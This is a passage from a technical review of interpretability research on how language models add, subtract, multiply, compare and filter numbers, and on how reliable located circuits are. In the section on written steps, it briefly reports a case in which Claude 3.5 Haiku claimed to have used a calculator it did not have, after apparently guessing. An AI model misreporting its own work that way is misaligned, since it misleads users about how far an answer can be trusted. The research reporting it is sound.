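These accounts overlap. Suppose a neuron fires when the answer leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of a circle of period 5, and Baeumel and colleagues would expect to find it in the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues inspected some of their highest-scoring neurons and found one in the units circuit for even answers and one in the hundreds circuit for answers from 900 to 999.

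The numbers of neurons look contradictory mainly because the studies asked different questions:

| Study | Neurons selected | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 per operation in Llama 3 8B | Set the other neurons in 16 layers to their averages |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 4,587 in GPT-J | Set all other neurons to their averages |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 in Llama 3.1 8B | Set the other neurons in one layer to zero |
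| Baeumel and colleagues | About 60% of a layer in Llama 3 8B | Swap the neurons for one digit between problems |

Researchers still disagree about whether the model forms a sum that later layers can use or whether many neurons support particular answers independently. Feucht and colleagues' results favour a shared sum, because rules that only raised the scores of number tokens could not explain why the result of 6 + 8 makes the model output "February". Nikankin and colleagues allow for neurons that pass information to later layers, so their account could accommodate this, but the mechanism it describes would then look much more like an algorithm.

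The term "heuristics" is still useful as a warning about reliability. The addition taught in schools has a rule for carrying that works for numbers of any length. None of these studies found such a rule. They found mechanisms that work over a certain range, with gaps inside it. The accounts also suggest different errors when numbers get larger than those the model handles well:

| Account | Likely errors on larger numbers |
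|---|---|
| Many simple rules | Irregular, wherever the rules give the right answer too little support |
| Circles with periods up to 100 | Last two digits right, hundreds wrong |
| A circuit for each digit | One digit wrong, often next to a carry |
| Rough size and last digit | Last digit right, answer off by a multiple of 10 |

These are inferences, because the main experiments used numbers small enough to fit in one token. Within that range, all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested made more mistakes on larger numbers.

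Amounts in financial accounts usually take several tokens, which creates a problem that none of the four explanations addresses. To add 412,650 and 305,480, a Llama model first has to write 718. But 412 + 305 is only 717, and the extra 1 is carried from 650 + 480 = 1,130. The model must therefore detect the carry before it writes the last three digits, 130.

### Subtraction

The angle account extends easily to subtraction, since reversing one angle only changes signs in the identities. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked nearly as well for a − 23 as for addition, restoring 7.1 of a possible 7.5 logits. But every problem subtracted 23, so the experiment doesn't test how a model combines two numbers that both vary.

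Addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each digit and found that the two operations shared only 9% to 20% of them. Nikankin and colleagues report that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. Evidence about how a model adds therefore doesn't show how it subtracts, for example to calculate a change in profit.

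Subtraction can also require borrowing from the tens, as in 121 − 107, where the units digit 7 is larger than 1. A Qwen model writes one digit at a time, so it must account for the borrowing before it writes the 1 of 14. If it doesn't, it will answer 24. Correctly subtracting the wrong row, operating costs, also gives 24, so it's impossible to tell from the answer alone whether the lookup or the arithmetic failed. The experiments on digit circuits excluded all problems that require borrowing.

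Experiments on subtraction have also mostly avoided negative answers, which are common in accounts. If income falls from 121 to 107, the change is −14. On a circle of period 10, 107 − 121 lands on 6, but the printed answer ends in 4. A model could determine which number is larger, subtract the smaller from the larger and add a minus sign, but whether models do this is an open question.

### Multiplication

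Multiplying long numbers is harder than adding them because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two factors. For each digit k of the answer, add the products whose positions sum to k and the carry r from the digit before:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, over all i + j = k

The digit is the remainder of ĉₖ after division by 10, and the quotient carries over to the next digit. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. ĉ₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. ĉ₂ is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408.

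In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing the last digit of the answer first. The last digit depends on one product of digits, but the fourth from the right depends on ten. With standard training, a two-layer model got fewer than 1% of the answers completely right. It learned the digits at both ends, but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer model failed in the same way.

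An identical two-layer model reached 100% after training on examples that at first included written steps. The researchers removed these steps a few at a time until only the problem and the answer remained. Bai and colleagues then examined how this model multiplied. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about them at an earlier token. In the second layer, heads collect the stored pairs needed for the next digit of the answer.

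The first head outputs a weighted sum of one vector for aᵢ and another for bⱼ, not the digits' product. Since that sum still identifies both digits, later MLPs can use it to produce the product. The model also represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, which arrange them as the ten corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits at one end and odd digits at the other.

The researchers could read ĉₖ from this model with a linear probe much more accurately than from the failed model. They then trained a new model without written steps, rewarding it for representing ĉₖ internally, and it learned to multiply. The two-layer network was therefore capable of the calculation, but the usual training had not produced a model that could do it.

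*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distances between the digits come from writing the problem on one line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But a language model receives its input as one line, so the grid doesn't help unless someone changes the architecture or gives the model a tool. Serialised tables pose a similar difficulty.

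These networks are tiny and only multiply, so their failures are weak evidence of how accurate large current models are. In pretrained models, researchers have mostly studied products below 1,000. In that range, Mamidanna and colleagues found that a restricted version of Llama 3.1 8B solved only 50% of the multiplication problems that the full model got right, compared with 77% of the addition problems. Multiplication may need more communication between tokens than addition, even with small numbers.

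### Division and growth rates

Most division experiments use problems with whole-number answers, such as 84 / 12. Only 482 pairs of positive numbers up to 100 divide exactly, so a model could have memorised many of them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested division by 5 with the remainder dropped, the helix did no better than a polynomial and worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size. Models may represent numbers in some other way when they divide.

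None of these studies examines the calculation 14 / 107 = 13.1%, which also requires producing decimals, rounding and converting to a percentage. The closest experiment is probably multiplication by 1.5, which is the same as a 50% increase. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on even numbers so that every answer was a whole number. The helix restored 5.2 logits and the real state 7.9, a much larger gap than in addition.

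A growth rate also takes more than one operation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can use an intermediate result internally. When it answered (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, but also fed into the multiplication that gave 27. Stolfo and colleagues tested older and smaller models on problems with three numbers and two operations. GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of them, and fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on these problems raised its accuracy to only about 40%.

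If Llama 3.1 8B subtracts in about the same layer in which it adds, it has only 13 layers left to divide and produce the first digits of the percentage, which may be too few. It could avoid the subtraction by calculating 121 / 107 = 1.131 and reading the growth rate from the decimals. An experiment could test this by patching a difference of 28 instead of 14 into the middle layers. If the answer roughly doubles, the model uses the difference to calculate the growth rate.

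### What written steps change

If a model writes "121 − 107 = 14" first, it separates the subtraction from the division, but each written step still relies on the mechanisms described above. If it then writes "14 / 107 = 13.1%" without intermediate steps, it has to do the division internally, which is the least understood part of the calculation.

Smaller steps help more. To divide 1,400 by 107, the model could write that 107 × 13 = 1,391, which leaves 9. The answer is 13 + 9/107, or about 13.1. These steps only require the model to multiply by a small number, subtract and round.

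A written step can also be a guess. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the attribution graph suggested that it had guessed. In another problem, the graph showed that it had calculated the square root it wrote down. The two kinds of step can look equally convincing, but a reader can recalculate both.

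## How models compare, rank and filter numbers

Many questions about accounts require comparing numbers, such as whether operating income rose, whether a debt ratio is within its permitted range, or which segment had the highest sales. Unless the numbers are close, comparing them takes less precision than subtracting them. Researchers have causally traced how models make several kinds of comparison, but with numbers in sentences, not tables.

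### Later years in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. On average, the total probability the model assigned to valid endings was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for invalid ones.

To find the components responsible, they changed the start year from 1732 to 1701 and used path patching. A component that normally raises the scores of years after 1732 will then raise those of years after 1701, so the model gives more probability to impossible end years, those before 1732. They first measured each component's direct effect on the output, then worked backwards to find the inputs to the components that mattered.

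The circuit has two main parts. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the last token. The MLPs in the last four layers, 8 to 11, do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three.

Each neuron always raises and lowers the same set of years, and only the strength varies. The correct cutoff moves with the start year, so the model has to combine many neurons. Together, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 already produce a rough greater-than pattern.

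When the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 1701, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its original score. When the circuit received 1701 and the rest received the real start year, GPT-2 gave more probability to end years before the real start year than to later ones.

The circuit also works for prices. On "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", it recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. But it is also active on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 wrongly predicts later years. The circuit can therefore cause errors when the end date comes first.

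### Checking an amount against a range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which the prompt gives all the numbers, whereas GPT-2 only had to continue a sentence with a plausible one. They told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it an amount. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

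One way to solve the task is to make two true-or-false checks and answer yes if both are true:

| Amount | Above 1.30? | Below 8.55? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | True | True | Yes |
| 9.50 | True | False | No |

If Alpaca works this way, replacing the second check in the run on 9.50 with its value from the run on 3.50 should change the answer to yes. The researchers looked for such variables with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They compared four explanations by the highest share of swaps that produced the predicted answer:

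| Proposed internal variable | Predicted answer | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check only | 90% | About 50% |
| Both checks | 86% | About 50% |
| Mid-point of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| The range as one unit | 72% | About 60% |

A subspace learned for the lower-bound check on the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on 2.51 to 5.51. The subspaces for both checks still worked when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These tests matter because Boundless DAS scored up to 69% even on a network with random weights, and that score fell to zero in the same kinds of test.

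The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched only the tokens from the amount onwards, but the range comes earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could store the range or its mid-point there and use it for the two checks at the amount.

### Choosing the larger of two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues traced comparison in more detail in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. In their account, it works in three steps:

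1. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the second number's last token. The two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so together they span a plane.
2. Neurons in the layer 14 MLP make local comparisons. For example, a neuron may respond when the second number is larger, but only if both numbers are within a certain range.
3. Neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these into a single direction that records which number is larger.

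The researchers identified six important neurons in each of the two MLPs. They also found that the model represents the result of the comparison as the position of the larger number rather than its value. When they patched the state from the run on 99 and 61 into a run on 12 and 61, the model answered 12. The patch had carried over the information that the first number was larger, and the model then read the first number from its own prompt. Representing the result as a position would suit a question such as "In which year was operating income higher?", where the answer is a label.

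The evidence is stronger for the plane at the second number than for the learned direction at the first. At the first number, swapping that one direction gave the predicted answer in 94% of tests, but swapping the whole state did so in only 7%. The rest of the state must have had an opposing effect, the pattern Tanyel and Ayvaz warn about. At the second number, swapping the plane worked in 81% of tests when the first number varied and 95% when the second did, close to the 83% and 99% for the whole state.

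The patching tests used only numbers at least 10 apart, so they don't show how the model distinguishes closer values. Hindupur and colleagues also note that their patches mostly show which components are sufficient, and that the model may reach the answer in other ways.

### Different notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a February 2026 paper by Yuchi, Du and Eisner, tested how well models compare two numbers when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were right every time. With mixed notation, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

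The models' internal states contained much more accurate information. In Mistral 7B, a linear probe recovered the size of numbers in either notation with a median error of 2.3% on the simple prompts and 19% on text from scientific papers. A second probe, trained to identify the larger number, was right at least 93% of the time in every model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the comparison task. In one version, they also trained a probe at the same time and added its error to the training objective, which rewards the model for representing the comparison clearly:

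| Model | Probe | Answer before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The gap between the first two columns probably overstates how much information the models encode but can't express in their answers. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model without fine-tuning had only one worked example. Llama 2 7B simply chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs closed most of the gap.

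Yuchi, Du and Eisner caution that their probes don't show whether the models use this information, because the experiments didn't change the internal comparison while a model was answering. The extra gain from training with the probe suggests that clearer representations help, but the training also changed other parts of the model.

The paper also reports 94.2% accuracy for GPT-4.1 and 92.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from 2025 that answer without written reasoning. When the numbers were within about 7% of each other, these two models were right only 75% to 85% of the time, and the small models did no better than chance, even with five examples in the prompt.

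### "1.2 billion" and "1,180 million"

Filings seldom use scientific notation, but they often mix "billion" with "million". The closest evidence comes from measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" For numbers r₁ and r₂ with unit scales s₁ and s₂, they define the margin between two quantities as

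margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin in base-10 logarithms is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply when it was near zero.

When two lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because the larger number favors 110 cm and the larger unit favors 1.2 m. A model that first converted both lengths to the same unit wouldn't depend so heavily on these cues.

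Sasaki and colleagues also used DAS to swap the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. This changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping the two converted lengths did. But the learned subspaces had 1,024 dimensions in total, so the test locates these variables only loosely.

Comparing "1.2 billion" with "1,180 million" presents the same conflict, because 1,180 is the larger number but a billion is the larger unit. The two amounts also differ by only 0.007 on a log10 scale. Neither study tested amounts of money, but their results suggest that a model answering immediately could easily choose the wrong one.

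Converting both amounts to millions would give the model 1,200 and 1,180, and the small models got same-notation comparisons like this right every time. But if "1.2 billion" is rounded, it could mean anything from 1,150 to 1,250 million, so the filing may not show which amount is larger without a more precise figure.

### The largest value in a column

No published study seems to have traced causally how a language model finds the largest value in a table column. The closest work, by Hindupur and colleagues, uses sentences containing three numbers. They found that Qwen2.5-7B marks the second and third numbers according to whether each is the largest so far. If quarterly sales were 31, 45 and 28, it would mark 45 as the largest so far, but not 28. The largest value is the last number marked this way, or the first number if neither of the others is. The researchers suggest that the model may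 use the marks like this to find the largest value, but they haven't tested it.

The evidence is weaker than for two numbers. Patching changed the scores of the possible answers, but it hardly ever changed the answer when the first or second number varied.

A table adds two complications. Because the income statement is written row by row, the model would have to compare 121 with 329 and 450 higher up the column while ignoring 107 right beside it. The study's prompts also put "The maximum of" before the numbers, whereas a table may come before the question. The model would then have to either mark the largest value in every column in advance or compare the values after reading the question.

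An attention head could make that later comparison by giving larger numbers more attention. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found this mechanism in 151 small transformers trained only to output the largest of a few numbers. In these models, attention rises exponentially with a number's size, and the head copies the number it attends to. The models gave the correct answer about 99.9% of the time.

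Such a head may fail on long columns. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) describes a small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew beyond that size, the head's attention spread almost evenly across the items. For example, if the largest value's attention score is 5 above all the others, it gets 91% of the attention in a column of 16 values but only 33% in a column of 300. An income statement is short enough to avoid this problem, but it may arise in a long list of transactions.

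To rank a column in descending order, a model has to find the maximum first and then, at each later step, the largest value it hasn't written yet. None of these experiments tests the later steps.

In financial accounts, a table of sales by segment usually ends with a total, so a model that only picks the largest number would answer "Total" when asked which segment had the highest sales. To answer correctly, it has to exclude the total row before comparing the segments.

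### Rows that meet a condition

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model selects items from a list. When a prompt asks for the fruit in a list, certain attention heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the fruit. The researchers copied the queries of these "filter heads" into a run that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose it in 86% of tests. The queries therefore contain the condition "is a fruit" separately from the list it is applied to.

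The same heads also handle other conditions. Copying their queries worked in 84% of tests for a person's profession and 50% for nationality, but only 4% for words that rhyme. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select an item of either kind in 65% of tests.

To find out whether the model needs these heads, the researchers blocked their attention from the last token to the rest of the prompt. They used only questions that the model normally answers correctly:

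| Task | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether a match exists | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model clearly needs the heads to select an item, but needs them much less to count matches or check whether there are any. The heads might help explain how it answers "Which segment is in Asia?", but probably not how it answers "How many segments made a loss?"

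All these results are for prompts with the question after the list. When the question came first, copying the queries had almost no effect, because the model mostly checked each item against the question as it read the list and stored the result in that item's state. To confirm this, the researchers replaced one item's state with the state it has when it is the right answer to a different question. The model then chose that item regardless of the current question.

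The main experiments used categories such as fruit and actor, not numerical conditions such as "above 200 million". Numerical conditions may be harder for a filter head. If a cell's state represents size along a single direction, the head's attention score can rise steadily with size, but it has no cutoff at 200. In the 2024 column, such a head would attend more to 450 than to 329, although both meet the condition.

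A cutoff requires a non-linear step, which the MLPs could provide. If the question comes before the table, the MLPs could compare each amount with 200 as the model reads it, much as Alpaca checked a price against a range it had already read. Numerical filters may therefore work better when the question comes first. Asking the same questions in both orders would be an easy way to test this.

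## Whether located circuits hold across prompts, tools and models

A circuit that explains a model's answers on one set of prompts may not explain its answers on another. Researchers used synthetic prompts in a fixed format, and often a single method, to locate most of the heads and neurons described so far. Several studies from 2026 varied the wording, the task or the tool, and their results support the findings on arithmetic better than those on table lookup.

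### Faithful, complete and minimal

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the name circuit in GPT-2 small, said a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal, according to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. A circuit is complete if the rest of the model can't do the same job without it, and minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

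*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives formulas for the first two. Let m(M) be the whole model's score on a task, such as its preference for 121 over 107. The score is m(C) after replacing everything outside the circuit C with average activations, m(M∖C) after replacing only the circuit, and m(∅) after replacing everything.

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

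completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because nothing should remain once it is gone.

Suppose heads A and B can each fetch 121 alone, while head D attends to delimiters without affecting the answer. The whole model scores 4.0, and the model with everything replaced scores 0:

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the rest | Faithfulness | Completeness |
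|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| A, B and D | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Head A alone passes the faithfulness test but fails the completeness test, because B takes over when A is missing. The circuit with all three heads passes both tests but isn't minimal, since D contributes nothing. A search that drops every head it can without hurting faithfulness would drop B, the backup, along with D.

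Removing a circuit's parts one at a time isn't enough to show that the circuit is minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can break when any single part is removed but still work when several are removed together. For example, if one head raises the preference for 121 by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing either changes the result but removing both doesn't.

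Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, while a circuit of 189 heads had a stronger preference than the whole model. The larger circuit performs better but is not an accurate copy of the model, because it leaves out parts that weaken this preference.

### Which locating methods do best

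Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding circuits on four tasks. One was adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and averaged the distance from 1. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Lower scores are better:

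| Method, on arithmetic | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several steps | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching of single edges | 0.01 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several steps (EAP-IG) | 0.00 |

Whole components score worse partly because the benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit of heads reaches each size limit sooner. The average also gives small circuits little weight, so a method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would still score below 0.04.

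EAP-IG was best overall in the benchmark, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that it did badly on a task in which Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. In the three largest models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by patching them one at a time, recovered 79–99%. The benchmark didn't include ACDC, and its score gives credit for a partial preference for the right answer, which accuracy doesn't.

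Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges either. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. EAP-IG distinguished the circuit's edges from the others with an AUROC of 0.71, while a simpler version of attribution patching reached 0.78. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), on a follow-up competition, reports good results from combining methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. Discarding those edges scored 0.01 on arithmetic, where EAP-IG had left no room for improvement.

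A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping a subspace learned by DAS produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer. The rate was 55% for swapping sparse autoencoder features and 58% for swapping ordinary dimensions of the hidden state. Mueller and colleagues consider these results only faint signs of success and suggest that the model may have no such variable.

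### Symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues found their arithmetic neurons using problems written only in symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the same neurons work in other formats. It presents each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code to three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

For each format and operation, researchers ranked the late-layer neurons by their effect at the last token on 100 problems, then tested the neurons common to all three rankings on another 100. In Llama 3 8B, these shared neurons came close to full faithfulness for addition and subtraction when the rankings included 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing them quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

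The faithfulness scores somewhat overstate how much the shared neurons contribute. A score of zero corresponds to a model with all its heads and MLPs replaced, but the test replaces only the late-layer neurons outside the shared set. Even with no neurons kept, the score would include the contribution of the working attention heads and early layers. The shared neurons also did better than random neurons in every format, and that comparison avoids this problem.

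Llama 3 8B solved 75% of multiplication problems written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

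They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format but sometimes activates it wrongly. However, the copied neurons raise the right answer's score, and they came from a run that had already found that answer. Copying them could therefore correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier, including a failure to bring the right numbers to the last token. The experiment didn't cover the attention heads that bring those numbers there. Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model worked on bare sums but failed on word problems and code.

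The shared neurons don't always seem to play the same role. On average, only 30.6% fell into exactly the same categories of rule in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably. The late arithmetic neurons carry over well between these formats, none of which was a table.

### Arithmetic and language

Answering a question about accounts takes both reading and arithmetic, so it matters whether these use separate circuits. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, then tested each circuit on the other tasks. Each circuit contained 2.5% of the model's edges. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B:

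| Circuit found on | Arithmetic in symbols | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in symbols | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two arithmetic circuits are nearly interchangeable, which agrees with the results on shared neurons. Neither works for subject-verb agreement, and Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate.

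The separation is less clear when circuits for other tasks are tested on arithmetic. The grammar circuit gets 0.24, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The circuit for spelling out a sum, such as turning "2 * 1 + 3" into words, gets 0.48, although that task involves no calculation. Some of the edges in an "arithmetic circuit" may therefore just read numbers and symbols.

The scores also depend only on the first token of the answer. For an answer of 27, the test on Qwen measures only the preference for the 2. A circuit could score well by representing the rough size of the answer and still get the last digit wrong.

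### Several mechanisms under one task name

Circuit searches usually average each edge's effect over all the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether this can merge different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding questions, which ask what a certain box contains, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

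| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit explains both tasks at least as well as the separate circuits do, even though neither separate circuit explains the other's task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

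Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on related variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. Among the five arithmetic pairs, circuits transferred in both directions in three and in one direction in the other two.

Binding circuits transferred less well between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' evidence that retrieval depends on an item's place in the list. If the same is true of tables, a circuit found with questions about revenue in the top row may not explain how the model finds net income at the bottom.

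Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred to the other variant. In the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than splitting prompts at random.

Circuits with different edges can also use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using words that are rare or common in the training data. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. Counting shared edges is therefore a poor way to compare mechanisms, and testing each circuit on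 the other's prompts is more informative.

That test must keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, which raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points in the Pythia experiments.

### Neurons and learned features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, so studies of features and studies of neurons may describe the same parts of a model in different terms. The paper compared the directions that each feature reads and writes with those of individual neurons, in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Features that matched one neuron in both their read and write directions accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers.

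They then searched three transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B for features matching the 28 addition neurons of Feucht and colleagues. Removing the contributions of the matching features lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 24.1% left after zeroing the neurons. Removing other features that wrote to the same subspace had little effect.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two results aren't independent, because the transcoders approximate the same MLP and the search started from known neurons and a known subspace. A stronger test would be to find the addition features first and only then compare them with the neurons.

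Features that don't match a neuron are less dependable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about a million features each, differing only in their random starting values, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. Nearly half of those matched single neurons. Some of the remaining features represent useful concepts, such as particular word pairs, that no single neuron captures.

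Attribution graphs built from sparse features can also make wrong predictions when a change alters which features are active. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the k features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If a change in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.9, the second feature drops to zero and the third rises from zero to 3.0. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts 5.0, 2.9 and 0.

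Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in small Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection of features in 74–89% of cases, and reducing a feature by a tenth did so in 19–25%. In one pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's median error in predicting the next layer's features was 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Reselecting the top features after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

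But the more accurate feature predictions gave worse estimates of the model's output on a grammar task. Their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Features that enter or leave the autoencoder's active set produce a larger change than the one inside the model, so part of the instability comes from the autoencoder. An autoencoder without a fixed number of active features had much smaller errors. Li didn't test arithmetic or large models, so it is unclear how much this affects graphs such as those for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

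### Undermined or narrowed?

These results arguably undermine circuit claims altogether. If many different sets of edges pass the same test, the published circuit is partly a product of the search method and its settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for some tiny networks and found many that passed all the usual criteria. A faithful circuit can also merge several mechanisms, in which case a single explanation of how it works would be wrong.

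The opposing argument is that an intervention remains valid even if the circuit isn't unique. Removing 20 heads stopped Qwen3-4B from finding cells in those tables, regardless of what other circuits a search might find. The differing Pythia circuits shared a core, and both the addition neurons and their transcoder counterparts were important. On this view, researchers should stop saying "the circuit for addition" and state which components matter, on which prompts and in which model.

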